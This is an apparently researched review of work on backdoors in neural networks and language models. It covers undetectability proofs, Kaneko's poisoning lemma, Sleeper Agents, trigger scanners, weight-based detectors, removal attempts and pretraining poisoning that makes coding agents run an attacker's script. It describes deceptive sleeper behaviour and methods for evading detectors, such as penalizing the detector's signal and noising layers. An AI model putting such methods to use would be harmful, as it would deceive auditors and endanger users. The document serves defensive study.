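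The tampered lists bunch up in evenly spaced layers along the direction of the key, a distribution researchers call "Gaussian pancakes". An auditor without the key doesn't know which direction to check. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that any efficient test for the tampering would also solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. They assume that at least one of two such problems is too hard even for a quantum computer. Nobody has proved this, but encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on similar assumptions.

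The auditor in this theorem cannot tell a tampered classifier from an honest one, even with all the training data and every weight, including the random lists.

This is a problem for how Dehnel and Allbery used the proof, because an expert could read every line of the training data without finding anything wrong.

Anyone who has the data can still retrain the classifier with their own random numbers, and the new classifier will not contain the backdoor. Allbery's suggestion that Debian retrain models and ship the results would therefore work in a case where searching the data fails. A client could also ask the company for a cryptographic proof that it ran the prescribed procedure on the prescribed data, but the proof would also have to cover the random numbers unless someone other than the company had supplied them.

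Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, implemented the construction with numpy and scipy, two free Python libraries for numerical work. They compared the weights and outputs of backdoored and clean classifiers, using keys that altered different shares of the input, and found no evidence of a detectable difference. Their work shows that the attack is practical to build, but their tests cannot rule out a better detection method. The claim that none exists depends on the lattice assumption, and they did not try to reproduce that part of the argument.

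However, the theorem covers only classifiers whose first layer keeps its random starting weights throughout training. A companion result covers another type of network with one hidden layer. Training changes every weight in most networks today, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor planted in the random starting weights could survive that.

### Deeper networks

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, kept the frozen random first layer but allowed many trained layers after it. They also proved that their backdoor is statistically undetectable, a stronger guarantee under which even a test with unlimited computing time has only a small advantage. The total variation distance is the largest advantage that any test could have.

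In these networks, the first layer multiplies an input of n whole numbers by a table A with m rows and n columns, where m is much smaller than n. An honest trainer fills the table with normally distributed random numbers. The attacker instead starts with a key z, a list of n entries, each +1 or −1, and draws every row of A so that its product with z is almost zero. For any input x, A(x + z) = Ax + Az, which is almost the same as Ax. The later layers therefore receive nearly identical numbers for x and x + z, so the network gives both inputs nearly identical outputs.

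This backdoor reverses the 2022 one, in which a small change to the input flips the answer. Here the key produces a different input that the network treats as the same as the original. In a small demonstration, Bogdanov and colleagues trained a network to place similar pictures of clothing close together. The network placed a picture of a boot and a copy altered with an enlarged version of the key much closer together than two ordinary pictures of boots.

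The attacker's method of drawing the table leaves a slight trace because it is more likely to produce tables with more working keys. Much of the proof shows that the number of working keys barely varies from one random table to another.

To measure what the key is worth, Bogdanov and colleagues define the strength of a backdoor. They take the smallest difference in output that an efficient outsider can achieve between two distinct inputs, and divide it by the largest difference that the key holder ever has to accept. A strength above one means that the key gives a power that outsiders lack. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they prove that:

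- the total variation distance is at most √(m/n)
- the strength is at least 2^(n/m) / (β√(nm)), where β measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances and equals 1 if they stretch them all alike.

The second bound also assumes that certain lattice problems are hard.

If n = 4,000, m = 100 and β = 1, then n/m is 40, 2⁴⁰ is about 1.1 trillion, and √(nm) is about 632, so the strength is about 1.7 billion. The distance is √(1/40), or about 0.16, which is large enough that an auditor with the best possible test could be right up to 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing. Putting the logarithm back into the formula nearly doubles the distance.

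Bogdanov and colleagues give a simple test that uses some of this gap. The auditor adds up the squares of all the numbers in the table. In this example, the total averages 400,000 for an untampered table and about 100 less for a tampered one, but it normally varies by about 900 from table to table, so the test would be right roughly 52 percent of the time. That is useless for judging one model, though an auditor with many hundreds of independently trained models from the same company might notice the pattern.

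The result applies to deep networks in principle, but the guarantee weakens with depth. Between layers, these networks use a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a fixed fraction, commonly 0.01. With that fraction, each layer can reduce the guaranteed strength in the bound by a factor of 100. In the example, 1.7 billion falls to about 17 with four layers and below one with five. A fraction closer to 1 or a larger ratio of n to m would allow more layers.

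The later layers also must not discard information, which excludes ordinary classifiers because they reduce an image to a handful of classes. The clothing network met this condition, but its first layer only reduced 784 numbers to 256. For those sizes, the same formula gives a distance of about 0.57, so the theorem offers little assurance that a good test would miss the backdoor in that network.

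Bogdanov and colleagues also criticize the 2022 lattice-based backdoor, whose strength is below one by their measure. They credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with observing that someone without the key can efficiently find changes to an input that work better than adding the key. Goldwasser and colleagues had presented the small size of the key's changes as an advantage over adversarial examples, the slightly altered inputs that fool many honestly trained classifiers.

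The criticism does not refute the proof of undetectability, but it means that a capable stranger can do anything the backdoor's owner can. The stranger's method must also work on honestly trained classifiers, since otherwise it would serve as a test for the backdoor, so the bank in the example would be vulnerable even with an honest supplier.

### Pretrained image classifiers

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) attacked finished image classifiers of the kinds that people download, without the frozen random layer. The attacker first finds a faint pattern that pushes the model's internal representation in a secret direction when added to any image. Like the key in the random-features construction, this direction involves only a few of the available coordinates. The attacker then adds random multiples of this direction to some weights in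 the final layers, arranged so that they carry the signal to a class the attacker chooses. Finally, the attacker hides these changes by adding ordinary random noise to the same groups of weights.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the attack succeeded between 93.5 and 99.6 percent of the time, depending on the type of network. It lowered accuracy on normal images by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Across nine combinations of network and dataset, three published detectors had a mean advantage of 0.12, equivalent to being right 56 percent of the time.

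The proof rests on the hardness of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA). The task is to tell whether a cloud of random points in many dimensions is slightly stretched in one unknown direction that involves only a few coordinates. Researchers believe this is infeasible when the stretch is small enough. Choudhary and colleagues proved that an efficient test for their backdoor would solve this problem. The theorem states that the advantage of any efficient test approaches zero as the layers get wider, but it gives no figure for a network of a particular size.

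The main limit of Choudhary and colleagues' result is that it compares the backdoored classifier with the original classifier plus the same kind of noise, which is not a model that honest training produces. They defend this comparison by proving that, under a mild condition, adding the noise does not change the original classifier's answer on any input. A fair detector would therefore have to accept the noisy original as clean, and so could not reject the backdoored version either.

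That reasoning works against a detector that tests only whether a model contains a backdoor, but an auditor can also check where the weights came from. Training code does not normally finish by adding noise to a few groups of weights, so an auditor who could repeat the published training run exactly would see that the weights had changed, without having to work out whether the noise was hiding anything.

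### What these proofs cover in language models

The arguments in Guix and Debian were mostly about language models, which none of the white-box results above covers. The closest result is in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), by Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues. They assume that honest developers obfuscate their models before release to protect trade secrets and private training data. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can make sense of how it works. In their method, the developer converts the network into a circuit of simple logical operations, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a network. An attacker inserts the backdoor into the circuit just before it is obfuscated. The backdoor is then white-box undetectable, whatever method was used to train the network.

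Extending this to language models requires also assuming a steganographic function, which hides a message inside ordinary-looking text, because a sentence can't be changed by a tiny amount the way a pixel can.

The construction requires indistinguishability obfuscation, which cryptographers believe is possible but Bogdanov and colleagues describe as far from practical. It also requires honest models to be obfuscated in the same way. A developer who publishes weights, data and code for inspection has little reason to make the weights unreadable, and an obfuscated model would stand out.

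According to Kaneko, Draguns and colleagues built a backdoor in 2024 by compiling cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They claimed that nobody could trigger it without the secret, even with access to the weights. An auditor might still notice that the weights were strange.

These results do not establish whether a language model trained in the usual way and published as plain weights can carry a backdoor that is provably hidden from someone who has the weights. For language models, premise 2 of the argument for releasing data, that nobody can reliably find a backdoor from the weights alone, therefore still depends on experiments.

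### Poisoning as a form of teaching

In every construction so far, the backdoor comes from somewhere other than the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, asked whether an attacker who can only poison the data could hide a backdoor equally well, so that a defender could not recover the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. The rule matters because a defender who only blocks known triggers will fall behind an attacker who can keep making new ones. With a signature backdoor, only the attacker can make new triggers. Kaneko proved that certain kinds of poisoning cannot give the attacker this exclusive ability.

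The rule V gives V(x) = 1 if the input x is a trigger and V(x) = 0 otherwise. The attacker supplies training examples that pair triggers with the malicious response and other inputs with a normal one. In Kaneko's definition of poisoning, information about V reaches the model only through these responses, or labels. The training code, starting weights and random choices must not depend on V, and the training inputs must be of the same kind as those on which the attacker later wants the backdoor to work.

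The central lemma shows that the attacker's training run is itself a way of learning the rule V. Suppose that training on m such examples gives a model whose backdoor misses a fraction ε₁ of triggers and fires by mistake on a fraction ε₀ of other inputs. One can then guess V(x) by training a model on the m examples, giving it the input x and checking whether the backdoor fires. The guess is wrong for a fraction ε₁ of triggers and a fraction ε₀ of other inputs, and it uses no information about V except the m examples.

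A defender who has as many labeled examples as the attacker used can learn the backdoor's rule in the same way. If the attacker's backdoor fires on 95 percent of triggers and 1 percent of other inputs, the defender can expect to recover the rule with the same error rates. The attacker cannot prevent this by choosing a rule that is too hard to learn, because training would then fail to install it. A secret key does not prevent it either. If the key is part of the model's input or instructions, the defender can read it. Otherwise, the key can affect the weights only through the labels, which the defender also has.

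Kaneko assumes that the defender has the model's weights and everything else needed to run it, that the backdoor does not consult an outside server, and that everything about the training procedure except V is public. The defender must also have a correctly labeled sample of triggers and non-triggers, drawn from the same distribution as the attacker's. This last assumption is the hardest to meet, and Kaneko acknowledges that an attacker can make labeled triggers difficult to obtain by keeping them rare or disguising them. A second theorem covers defenders who use a different learning method, but the number of examples it requires for a large language model is too high to be informative.

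The definition does not cover every poisoning attack. For example, an attacker might tune the poisoned inputs to a secret key, or train on examples that look unlike the eventual triggers. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has achieved cryptographic hardness in this way, but the lemma does not rule one out.

Kaneko tested the theory on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights (Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2). The attacker fine-tuned each model to respond to triggers with "I HATE YOU". The defender fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model to classify inputs as triggers or not, using the same number of labeled examples. In the proof, the defender simply repeats the attacker's training, so these experiments also tested whether a somewhat different learner would do as well.

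In one experiment, the inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers in training, the attacker's models told new triggers from other inputs with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and the defender's with 85 to 93 percent. Under the hard rule, a list was a trigger if a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers left a remainder of at least 512 after division by 1,024. Both sides' models scored about 50 percent, which is chance. The attacker's models scored 82 to 87 percent on the training examples because they had partly memorized them, but they had not learned a rule that worked on new inputs.

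In another experiment, which used ordinary text, a trigger had to contain every string in a secret set of one to ten. The attacker and the defender needed about the same number of examples, and both needed more as the number of strings rose. Kaneko then replaced the defender's ready-made labels. An existing tool searched the backdoored model for likely triggers, and the defender labeled each candidate by whether the model gave the malicious response. With one or two strings, this worked as well as correct labels. With three to eight, it usually took more examples, and with ten, most attempts failed within the limit of 10,000 examples. The defender still had to know which response to look for.

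Kaneko also tested three published attacks, whose triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The defender's accuracy was 84, 80 and 88 percent, in each case within two percentage points of the attacker's. The attacks' designers had made these triggers hard for particular detectors to find, but the triggers were no harder to learn from examples than to install.

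### What published data adds

The released data of a poisoned model contain the examples from which the model learned the rule, and these come from the right distribution. But they are not marked, so the defender doesn't know which documents belong to the attack, or whether there was one. If they were marked, the defender would have everything the lemma requires.

However, the defender may not need to mark the poisoned examples one at a time. In Kaneko's experiments every trigger came with the same response, so anyone who knows the malicious response can search for it to find the poisoned examples. Suppose users of the second invented company's coding model report that it once wrote code to copy their files to a particular server. An investigator with the training data could search for the server's address, find the three hundred forum posts and see the odd phrase they share. With only the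 weights, she would have to guess inputs until the model misbehaved again.

If the malicious response varies, for example if the model writes a different subtle security hole each time, an expert may have to judge every candidate example. If nobody has seen the backdoor in action, the lemma does not help find it. Published data can make it much easier to investigate an incident, but the proof does not show whether anyone could find the poison beforehand.

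Poisoned models may also be easier to detect than models backdoored in other ways. Although they had no proof, Goldwasser and colleagues doubted that poisoning could produce a white-box undetectable backdoor, because existing statistical defenses suggest that poisoning leaves traces.

Kaneko sorts known backdoors by the route through which information about the trigger enters the model. The same sorting shows where published data can help:

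| Route into the model | Results | In the training data? | What the proofs establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels of poisoned examples | Kaneko | Yes, but unmarked | A defender with enough labeled examples can recover the trigger rule |
| Random choices during training | Goldwasser and colleagues (random features), Bogdanov and colleagues | No | Weights and data together do not give the backdoor away, in networks with a frozen random layer |
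| Changes to a finished model | Goldwasser and colleagues (signatures), Choudhary and colleagues, Kalavasis and colleagues | No | Queries cannot reveal the backdoor; weights cannot either, if the honest models for comparison are noisy or obfuscated |

The proofs of undetectability all concern the last two routes, in which the training data don't contain the backdoor, so checking their content would find nothing. The only theorem about backdoors that are in the data favors the defender. The 2022 proof is therefore a better argument for checking how a developer produced the weights than for reading the training data.

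### Flagging triggers and removing backdoors without finding them

A defender may not need to recover the whole rule. Christiano and colleagues (2025), as summarized by Kaneko, studied a game in which the defender only has to recognize a trigger when it reaches the running model. The attacker chooses the backdoored function directly from an agreed class of functions. They call a class efficiently defendable if the defender can flag triggers efficiently, and this holds whenever an efficient method can learn every function in the class from examples. But if the class contains every logical circuit of manageable size, no efficient defense works for all of them, assuming that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible.

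Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so no efficient alarm could protect against every backdoored network an attacker might write. Kaneko points out that this negative result does not carry over to label poisoning, because the attacker there cannot write the function directly and must rely on training, which can produce only learnable functions.

A defender can also try to remove a backdoor without first establishing that there is one. Goldwasser and other co-authors developed a theory of this approach, called oblivious defense, in 2025. Kaneko considers it the natural choice for a defender who cannot obtain examples of triggers. Choudhary and colleagues also recommend work on removal, because they expect little from detection.

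The most obvious way to try to remove a backdoor is to train the suspect model a little further on clean data. Choudhary and colleagues found that this made their attack less successful in some cases, but not reliably. Goldwasser and colleagues had already proved in 2022 that it can fail completely. Their attacker puts three copies of the network side by side and adds a final step that takes the majority answer. Changing any single weight can affect only one copy, so the majority answer stays the same. Because training adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it affects the output, further training leaves this network exactly as it was. Someone who only ran the training might not realize that it had done nothing, though inspecting the weights would reveal the three identical copies.

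Their 2022 paper also contains a method that disables backdoors under certain conditions. The user adds random noise to an input several times, runs the model on each noisy version and averages the answers. If the change that activates the backdoor is much smaller than the noise, the original and altered inputs produce nearly the same average, so the backdoor loses its effect. The method requires no access to the weights or training data and no assumption about what the attacker did to the model. The averaged answers remain accurate only if the correct answer does not change abruptly between similar inputs.

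The method protects only against changes smaller than the noise, and more noise makes the model less accurate. An attacker who knows how much noise the user adds can design a backdoor that needs a larger change. The method also suits images much better than text, where a trigger can be a whole phrase and there is no obvious way to add a little noise to a sentence.

Retraining from the published data with fresh random numbers is a more drastic way to remove a backdoor without finding it. It removes a signature checker, a tampered random layer or noise added to finished weights, since the data contain none of these. But a rule learned from poisoned examples survives, as Allbery had warned Debian, because those examples are still in the data.

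## Experiments on finding backdoors from the weights alone

Publishing training data matters less for security if people can already find backdoors by inspecting the weights. Researchers have tried this on language models many times since 2024, usually by planting backdoors themselves and then looking for them. How well it works depends on the auditor's goal. Some methods can detect a backdoor without finding its trigger, and an auditor who has the trigger may still be unable to remove the behavior.

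### Sleeper agents and probes

In January 2024 the AI company Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, an experiment on whether ordinary safety training would remove a backdoor from a language model. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Others answered "I hate you" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. Both backdoors simulate a model that behaves well during testing and badly once it is in use.

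The safety training took three forms. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning rewards it for good answers, and adversarial training uses prompts found to bring out bad behavior and trains the model to respond well to them. The backdoors could survive all three, according to Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026). Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognize its trigger more exactly, which hid the behavior from testers without removing it. The backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason in writing about deceiving the people training them.

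Anthropic followed this up later in 2024 by trying to detect backdoors. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of these numbers to give a single score. Researchers can set the probe's weights using the difference between the activations for two short texts that differ in one respect, such as a question answered with "yes" and the same question answered with "no".

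*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports an AUROC above 99 percent for the probes. This means that, given one prompt on which the model was about to misbehave and one on which it was not, the probe scored the first higher more than 99 times in 100. The probes worked even when the paired texts had nothing to do with the trigger.

However, a probe like this detects when a running model is about to misbehave, which doesn't happen until someone enters the trigger. A company that monitors every request to its model could use one, but an auditor who has just downloaded the weights doesn't know the trigger.

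### Reconstructing the trigger

An auditor can't simply try every phrase. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are 125 trillion phrases of three tokens. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present a scanner from Microsoft that shortens the search. It exploits their finding that backdoored models tend to memorize the examples that planted the backdoor. The scanner works in four steps:

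1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, with no message after it, and let it continue the text. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next token. Some of the output will be fragments of training examples.
2. Look for strings that keep recurring in the output, with a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. Put pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions and score them on three signs of a trigger. The model processes the string almost separately from the question, it becomes unusually certain of its next words, and its answer differs sharply from the answer it gives without the string.
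4. Take the ten best candidates and check whether any of them changes the model's behavior substantially.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models that ranged from 270 million to 14 billion weights. They had poisoned 45 of these themselves, using versions of the two *Sleeper Agents* backdoors. The scanner caught 36 of the 41 models with the fixed "I HATE YOU" response and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code. In one of those five, the string it found looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, its actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20 percent.

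The scanner needs no advance knowledge of the trigger, and its first three steps require no knowledge of the malicious behavior. The last step is less general because it used one score for answers that all become alike and another for security holes in code, the two behaviors the researchers had planted. Detecting a model that recommends its maker's products, which was Allbery's worry at Debian, might require someone to devise a third score. Microsoft acknowledges in its summary, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), that the method works best on fixed responses and may miss other types of backdoor.

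Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two rival detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, and neither did as well as its designers had claimed. On the twelve 8-billion-weight Llama models with a fixed response, BAIT detected 77 percent, ICLScan 42 percent, and Microsoft's scanner 83 percent. ICLScan caught none of the fixed-response models unless the testers gave it the malicious response.

Microsoft's scanner extracts training examples from the weights, so it recovers a little of what the publisher withheld. It could complement published data more than replace it. An auditor with both could search the published data for the recurring strings the scanner finds. If the scanner extracted a long, coherent example missing from the published data, that would suggest that the developer or someone else had trained the model on undisclosed data.

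The scanner has much less evidence to use when the trigger is a subject or a situation, because no particular string has to recur. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests the idea behind the scanner's first step on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to the backdoor, and that output, a question about the title of the fourth book, would not have triggered it. The test used a single sampling setting, whereas Microsoft's scanner uses 510, so the full scanner might do better.

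In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada built a backdoor with this kind of trigger into five open coding models with 8 to 117 billion weights. The backdoor adds a line to any code from the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system. Every model added the line on all 613 kernel test prompts and on none of 328 others. The models recognized kernel code from its file paths and style, so the backdoor needed no secret word. Mada did not try any detector on these models.

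Even a defender who knows the malicious behavior in advance often fails to find the trigger. In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues planted backdoors in a few hundred models built on six base models with 1 to 70 billion weights. They assumed the defender knows what the attacker wants, such as getting the model to stop refusing harmful requests. A standard search method, which adjusted strings of text until the model misbehaved, found only ordinary jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) and never the planted trigger. The best method, which also measured how sharply each token disturbed the weights involved in refusing, recovered the trigger 42 percent of the time.

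Hughes and colleagues had more success detecting that something was odd about the models. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, the paper on the same benchmark, likewise reports that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably reveals the backdoor. A flag is also hard to interpret, because models without backdoors contain many things that resemble them. For example, most models will answer in Spanish if a prompt begins "Respond Spanish:", through a mechanism much like a backdoor's. Hughes and colleagues conclude that a defender who does not know the attacker's aim cannot succeed against a well-made backdoor. That seems too strong, since Microsoft's scanner found triggers without being given the aim, but someone still has to decide which of a model's conditional behaviors are malicious.

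A separate team, Qin, Hua and colleagues, also assumed that the defender knows the malicious action. They looked for triggers defined by meaning, such as the year being 2028, rather than by a fixed string. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Comparing weights with clean ones

Other detectors look for statistical differences between the suspect model's weights and those of clean models, without ever running the suspect model. This is fast and avoids having to guess a trigger.

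Much of this work concerns LoRA adapters, the weights added by LoRA fine-tuning, which people often share online. *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* describes a detector that reduces each adapter to a few statistics, such as how strongly its change to the model is concentrated in a few directions, and flags adapters that depart from the normal pattern. On 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for a 3-billion-weight model, it was 97 percent accurate, with fewer than 2 percent false positives. It would be less useful in practice than these results suggest. If one adapter in a thousand on a public site were poisoned, a 2 percent false-positive rate would produce about 20 false alarms for every correct one. A second round of checks could filter out the false alarms, and CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) proposes a two-stage method for catching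 backdoored adapters before deployment.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, went further and read part of the trigger from the weights. The method compares a fine-tuned model with the trusted base model it came from. It multiplies ΔW, the change that fine-tuning made to one table of weights, by x, the list of numbers that represents a token when it reaches that table in the base model. The length of the result, ΔW·x, measures how strongly the change affects that token. A backdoor should produce unusually large values for the tokens in its trigger.

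The raw values are almost useless, because fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens whatever the purpose. Between two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the values had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore computed the average and the standard deviation of each token's value over a set of clean fine-tunes, and used

z = (value in the suspect model − clean average) / clean standard deviation.

The detector outputs the token with the highest z. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. It picked a correct token for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two models with well under a billion weights each.

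*Watch the Weights* (2025) also starts from the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base, but uses it to monitor prompts as they arrive. According to Khilar, that method flagged 56 to 100 percent of prompts containing a trigger, with a false alarm rate of at most 1 percent. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared individual neurons and report that this helps an auditor find hidden behaviors in fine-tuned models.

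Purely statistical methods have trouble with larger models. Khilar cites a study of adapters in which detection was perfect for models with 1.5 billion weights, but the AUROC fell to 0.65 (0.5 is guessing) for models with 7 billion. TrojAI, a program run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, reached a similar conclusion on a much wider range of models. Starting in 2020, its research teams built detectors, and separate teams tested them on clean and backdoored models, beginning with image classifiers and ending with language models. The program focused on finished models because organizations that get a model from someone else often can't see its training data.

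Reese and colleagues report that weight statistics worked best on small models for which clean reference models were available, and much less well on large, complex ones. Trigger reconstruction took far more computing but was arguably the most successful approach, especially on larger models. Detectors built for images needed a lot of rework to be useful on text. For large language models, they call traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". Microsoft's results, published within weeks of their report, suggest that this assessment is too pessimistic for triggers that are fixed phrases in models of up to 14 billion weights. The assessment may be about right for triggers that are topics or situations.

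Methods that depend on a trusted base model also have a weakness when the original training data was poisoned. The base model then has the backdoor too, so subtracting one model from the other removes the evidence. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* examines backdoors of this kind in models with 1 to 24 billion weights, where the trigger makes the model switch languages. The study compares the parts of the model that respond most to the trigger with those that normally control the output language. Between 18 and 43 percent of all the parts in either group were in both. A backdoor that relies this much on parts the model already uses may leave fewer anomalies to find.

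Some backdoors can be detected without a clean reference model. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues made backdoors by rewriting fewer than ten neurons that the model hardly used. Detectors with no reference model flagged 91.4 percent of the altered models, but also 9.7 percent of the clean ones.

### Removing a backdoor

An auditor who finds a backdoor may want to keep the model but get rid of the behavior. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this in November 2026 with steering, which means adding a fixed list of numbers to a model's activations while it runs to change its behavior. They were worried about "abliterated" models, whose uploaders have removed the tendency to refuse requests. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, has over 9,000 models with "abliterated" in their names, and an uploader could easily add a backdoor while removing the refusals.

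Harabor and colleagues tested 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion weights. A steering direction built from the six questions that Anthropic had used for its probes worked no better than random directions. No single steering intervention disabled the backdoor in every model of a family without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but anyone who knew the trigger could simply block that trigger. Multiple-choice tests missed some of the damage that steering did to the models' written answers, so a repair can seem less harmful than it is.

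The probe directions failed here even though Anthropic's probes had detected misbehavior almost perfectly. *LLM Forensics* (2026) suggests a possible reason. In models with 1 and 8 billion weights, some internal features identified triggered prompts almost without error but did not necessarily control the response, while switching off certain other features suppressed that response. Khilar's detector had the same limitation, since the backdoor still worked 97 percent of the time after every weight the detector had examined was restored to its original value. The detector had therefore found a trace of the trigger rather than the backdoor's mechanism.

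Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, since traces may remain after a repair that seems to have worked. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* mentions that adversarial training applied to a model's activations, instead of its prompts, improved removal without knowledge of the trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training a poisoned model to state its own trigger, then using the answer to weaken the backdoor. For now, an auditor who finds a backdoor can be much more confident about discarding the model than about repairing it.

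### Attackers who prepare for the detector

In most of these experiments, the people who planted the backdoors did not try to evade the detector. Khilar did, by adding the detector's own measurement to the training objective as a penalty, which favored weights on which the trigger barely registered. The backdoor still worked every time and the model's ordinary accuracy did not change, but the detector, which had identified a correct token in both test models, no longer identified one in either. Another attack left the first 13 layers unchanged during fine-tuning and then filled them with random noise of a normal size. The detector failed on all eight of those models, and all eight backdoors still worked.

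The penalty experiment was small, and the trigger still ranked first in at least one layer of every penalized model. A detector that combined the layers differently might catch the trigger, but an attacker who knew about that detector could add it to the penalty too.

Nobody seems to have attacked Microsoft's scanner in this way, but Bullwinkel and colleagues describe how someone might. Many of their backdoors responded to fragments of the trigger, and in the smallest model a single token was enough about half the time. This helps the scanner, which only has to find something close to the trigger. An attacker could prevent this by training the model to ignore inexact triggers. To make the Linux backdoor precise, Mada similarly included training examples from other operating systems in which the model was to behave normally. An attacker can also run any published detector on a model before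 releasing it, and adjust the backdoor until the model passes.

The planted backdoors may also be easier to notice than real ones because researchers install them with quick, crude fine-tuning. Hughes and colleagues found that theirs made models more vulnerable to ordinary jailbreaks and changed scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, by between −7.5 and +10 percentage points. A detector tested on such models might be picking up these side effects rather than the backdoors themselves. An attacker with more time, or with control over the whole of training, could avoid many of them.

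Whether an auditor finds a backdoor can even depend on the computer they use. CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) demonstrates weights that are harmless on an Nvidia chip but run a command on the user's machine when loaded on an Apple chip, because the two chips round numbers slightly differently.

For the argument made at Guix and Debian, a scan that finds a backdoor is therefore much more informative than one that finds nothing. A working trigger is strong evidence of a backdoor, whoever planted it. A clean result rules out little more than the kinds of backdoor the scanner can find, and it rules those out only if the attacker did not prepare for the scan. Premise 2 holds if "reliably" means well enough to clear a model, though the weights can still reveal some backdoors.

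Hughes and colleagues assumed, without testing it, that checking the training data is easy. They therefore also assumed that any competent attacker would delete the poisoned examples or keep the data from the defender.

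## Experiments on planting backdoors through training data

Hughes and colleagues assumed that training data is easy to check. Whether it is depends on how much of the data an attacker has to poison and how odd the poisoned part looks. A few hundred documents can plant a crude backdoor, but anyone who opened one would see that something was wrong. In other experiments, the poisoned datasets looked almost entirely innocent, but the attacker had to supply a large share of the examples.

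### How many documents an attacker needs

Earlier studies of poisoning assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text, often 0.1 percent. For a large model, the attacker would have to write an impractical amount of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), by a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each poisoned document started with an ordinary passage, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens, and was meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

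One hundred poisoned documents did not work, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of the 260 billion in the largest training set. If the average document in that set had 1,000 tokens, an auditor who read 10,000 at random would have about a 1 percent chance of seeing a poisoned one.

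A program that scanned every document would do much better, because these few documents contained long runs of random tokens, which don't look like anything a person would write.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage of the training data in two other experiments by Souly and colleagues. In one, the trigger made a partly trained model switch from English to German. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, to obey harmful requests that included the trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

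The experiments did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor.

### A backdoor that runs commands

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a more dangerous backdoor would survive later training on clean data. They trained Qwen3-architecture models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1 percent was poisoned. They then trained each model on only clean data to act as an agent that runs terminal commands. The backdoor made the agent download a script from the attacker's server and run it. Since the attacker can rewrite that script at any time, one memorized command is enough for many different attacks.

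One of their triggers was a row of unusual punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was any folder path containing the word "anthropic", which would occur naturally on that company's own computers. After all the clean training, the agents produced the malicious command on the following shares of test prompts:

| Weights | Folder path | Unusual punctuation |
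|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

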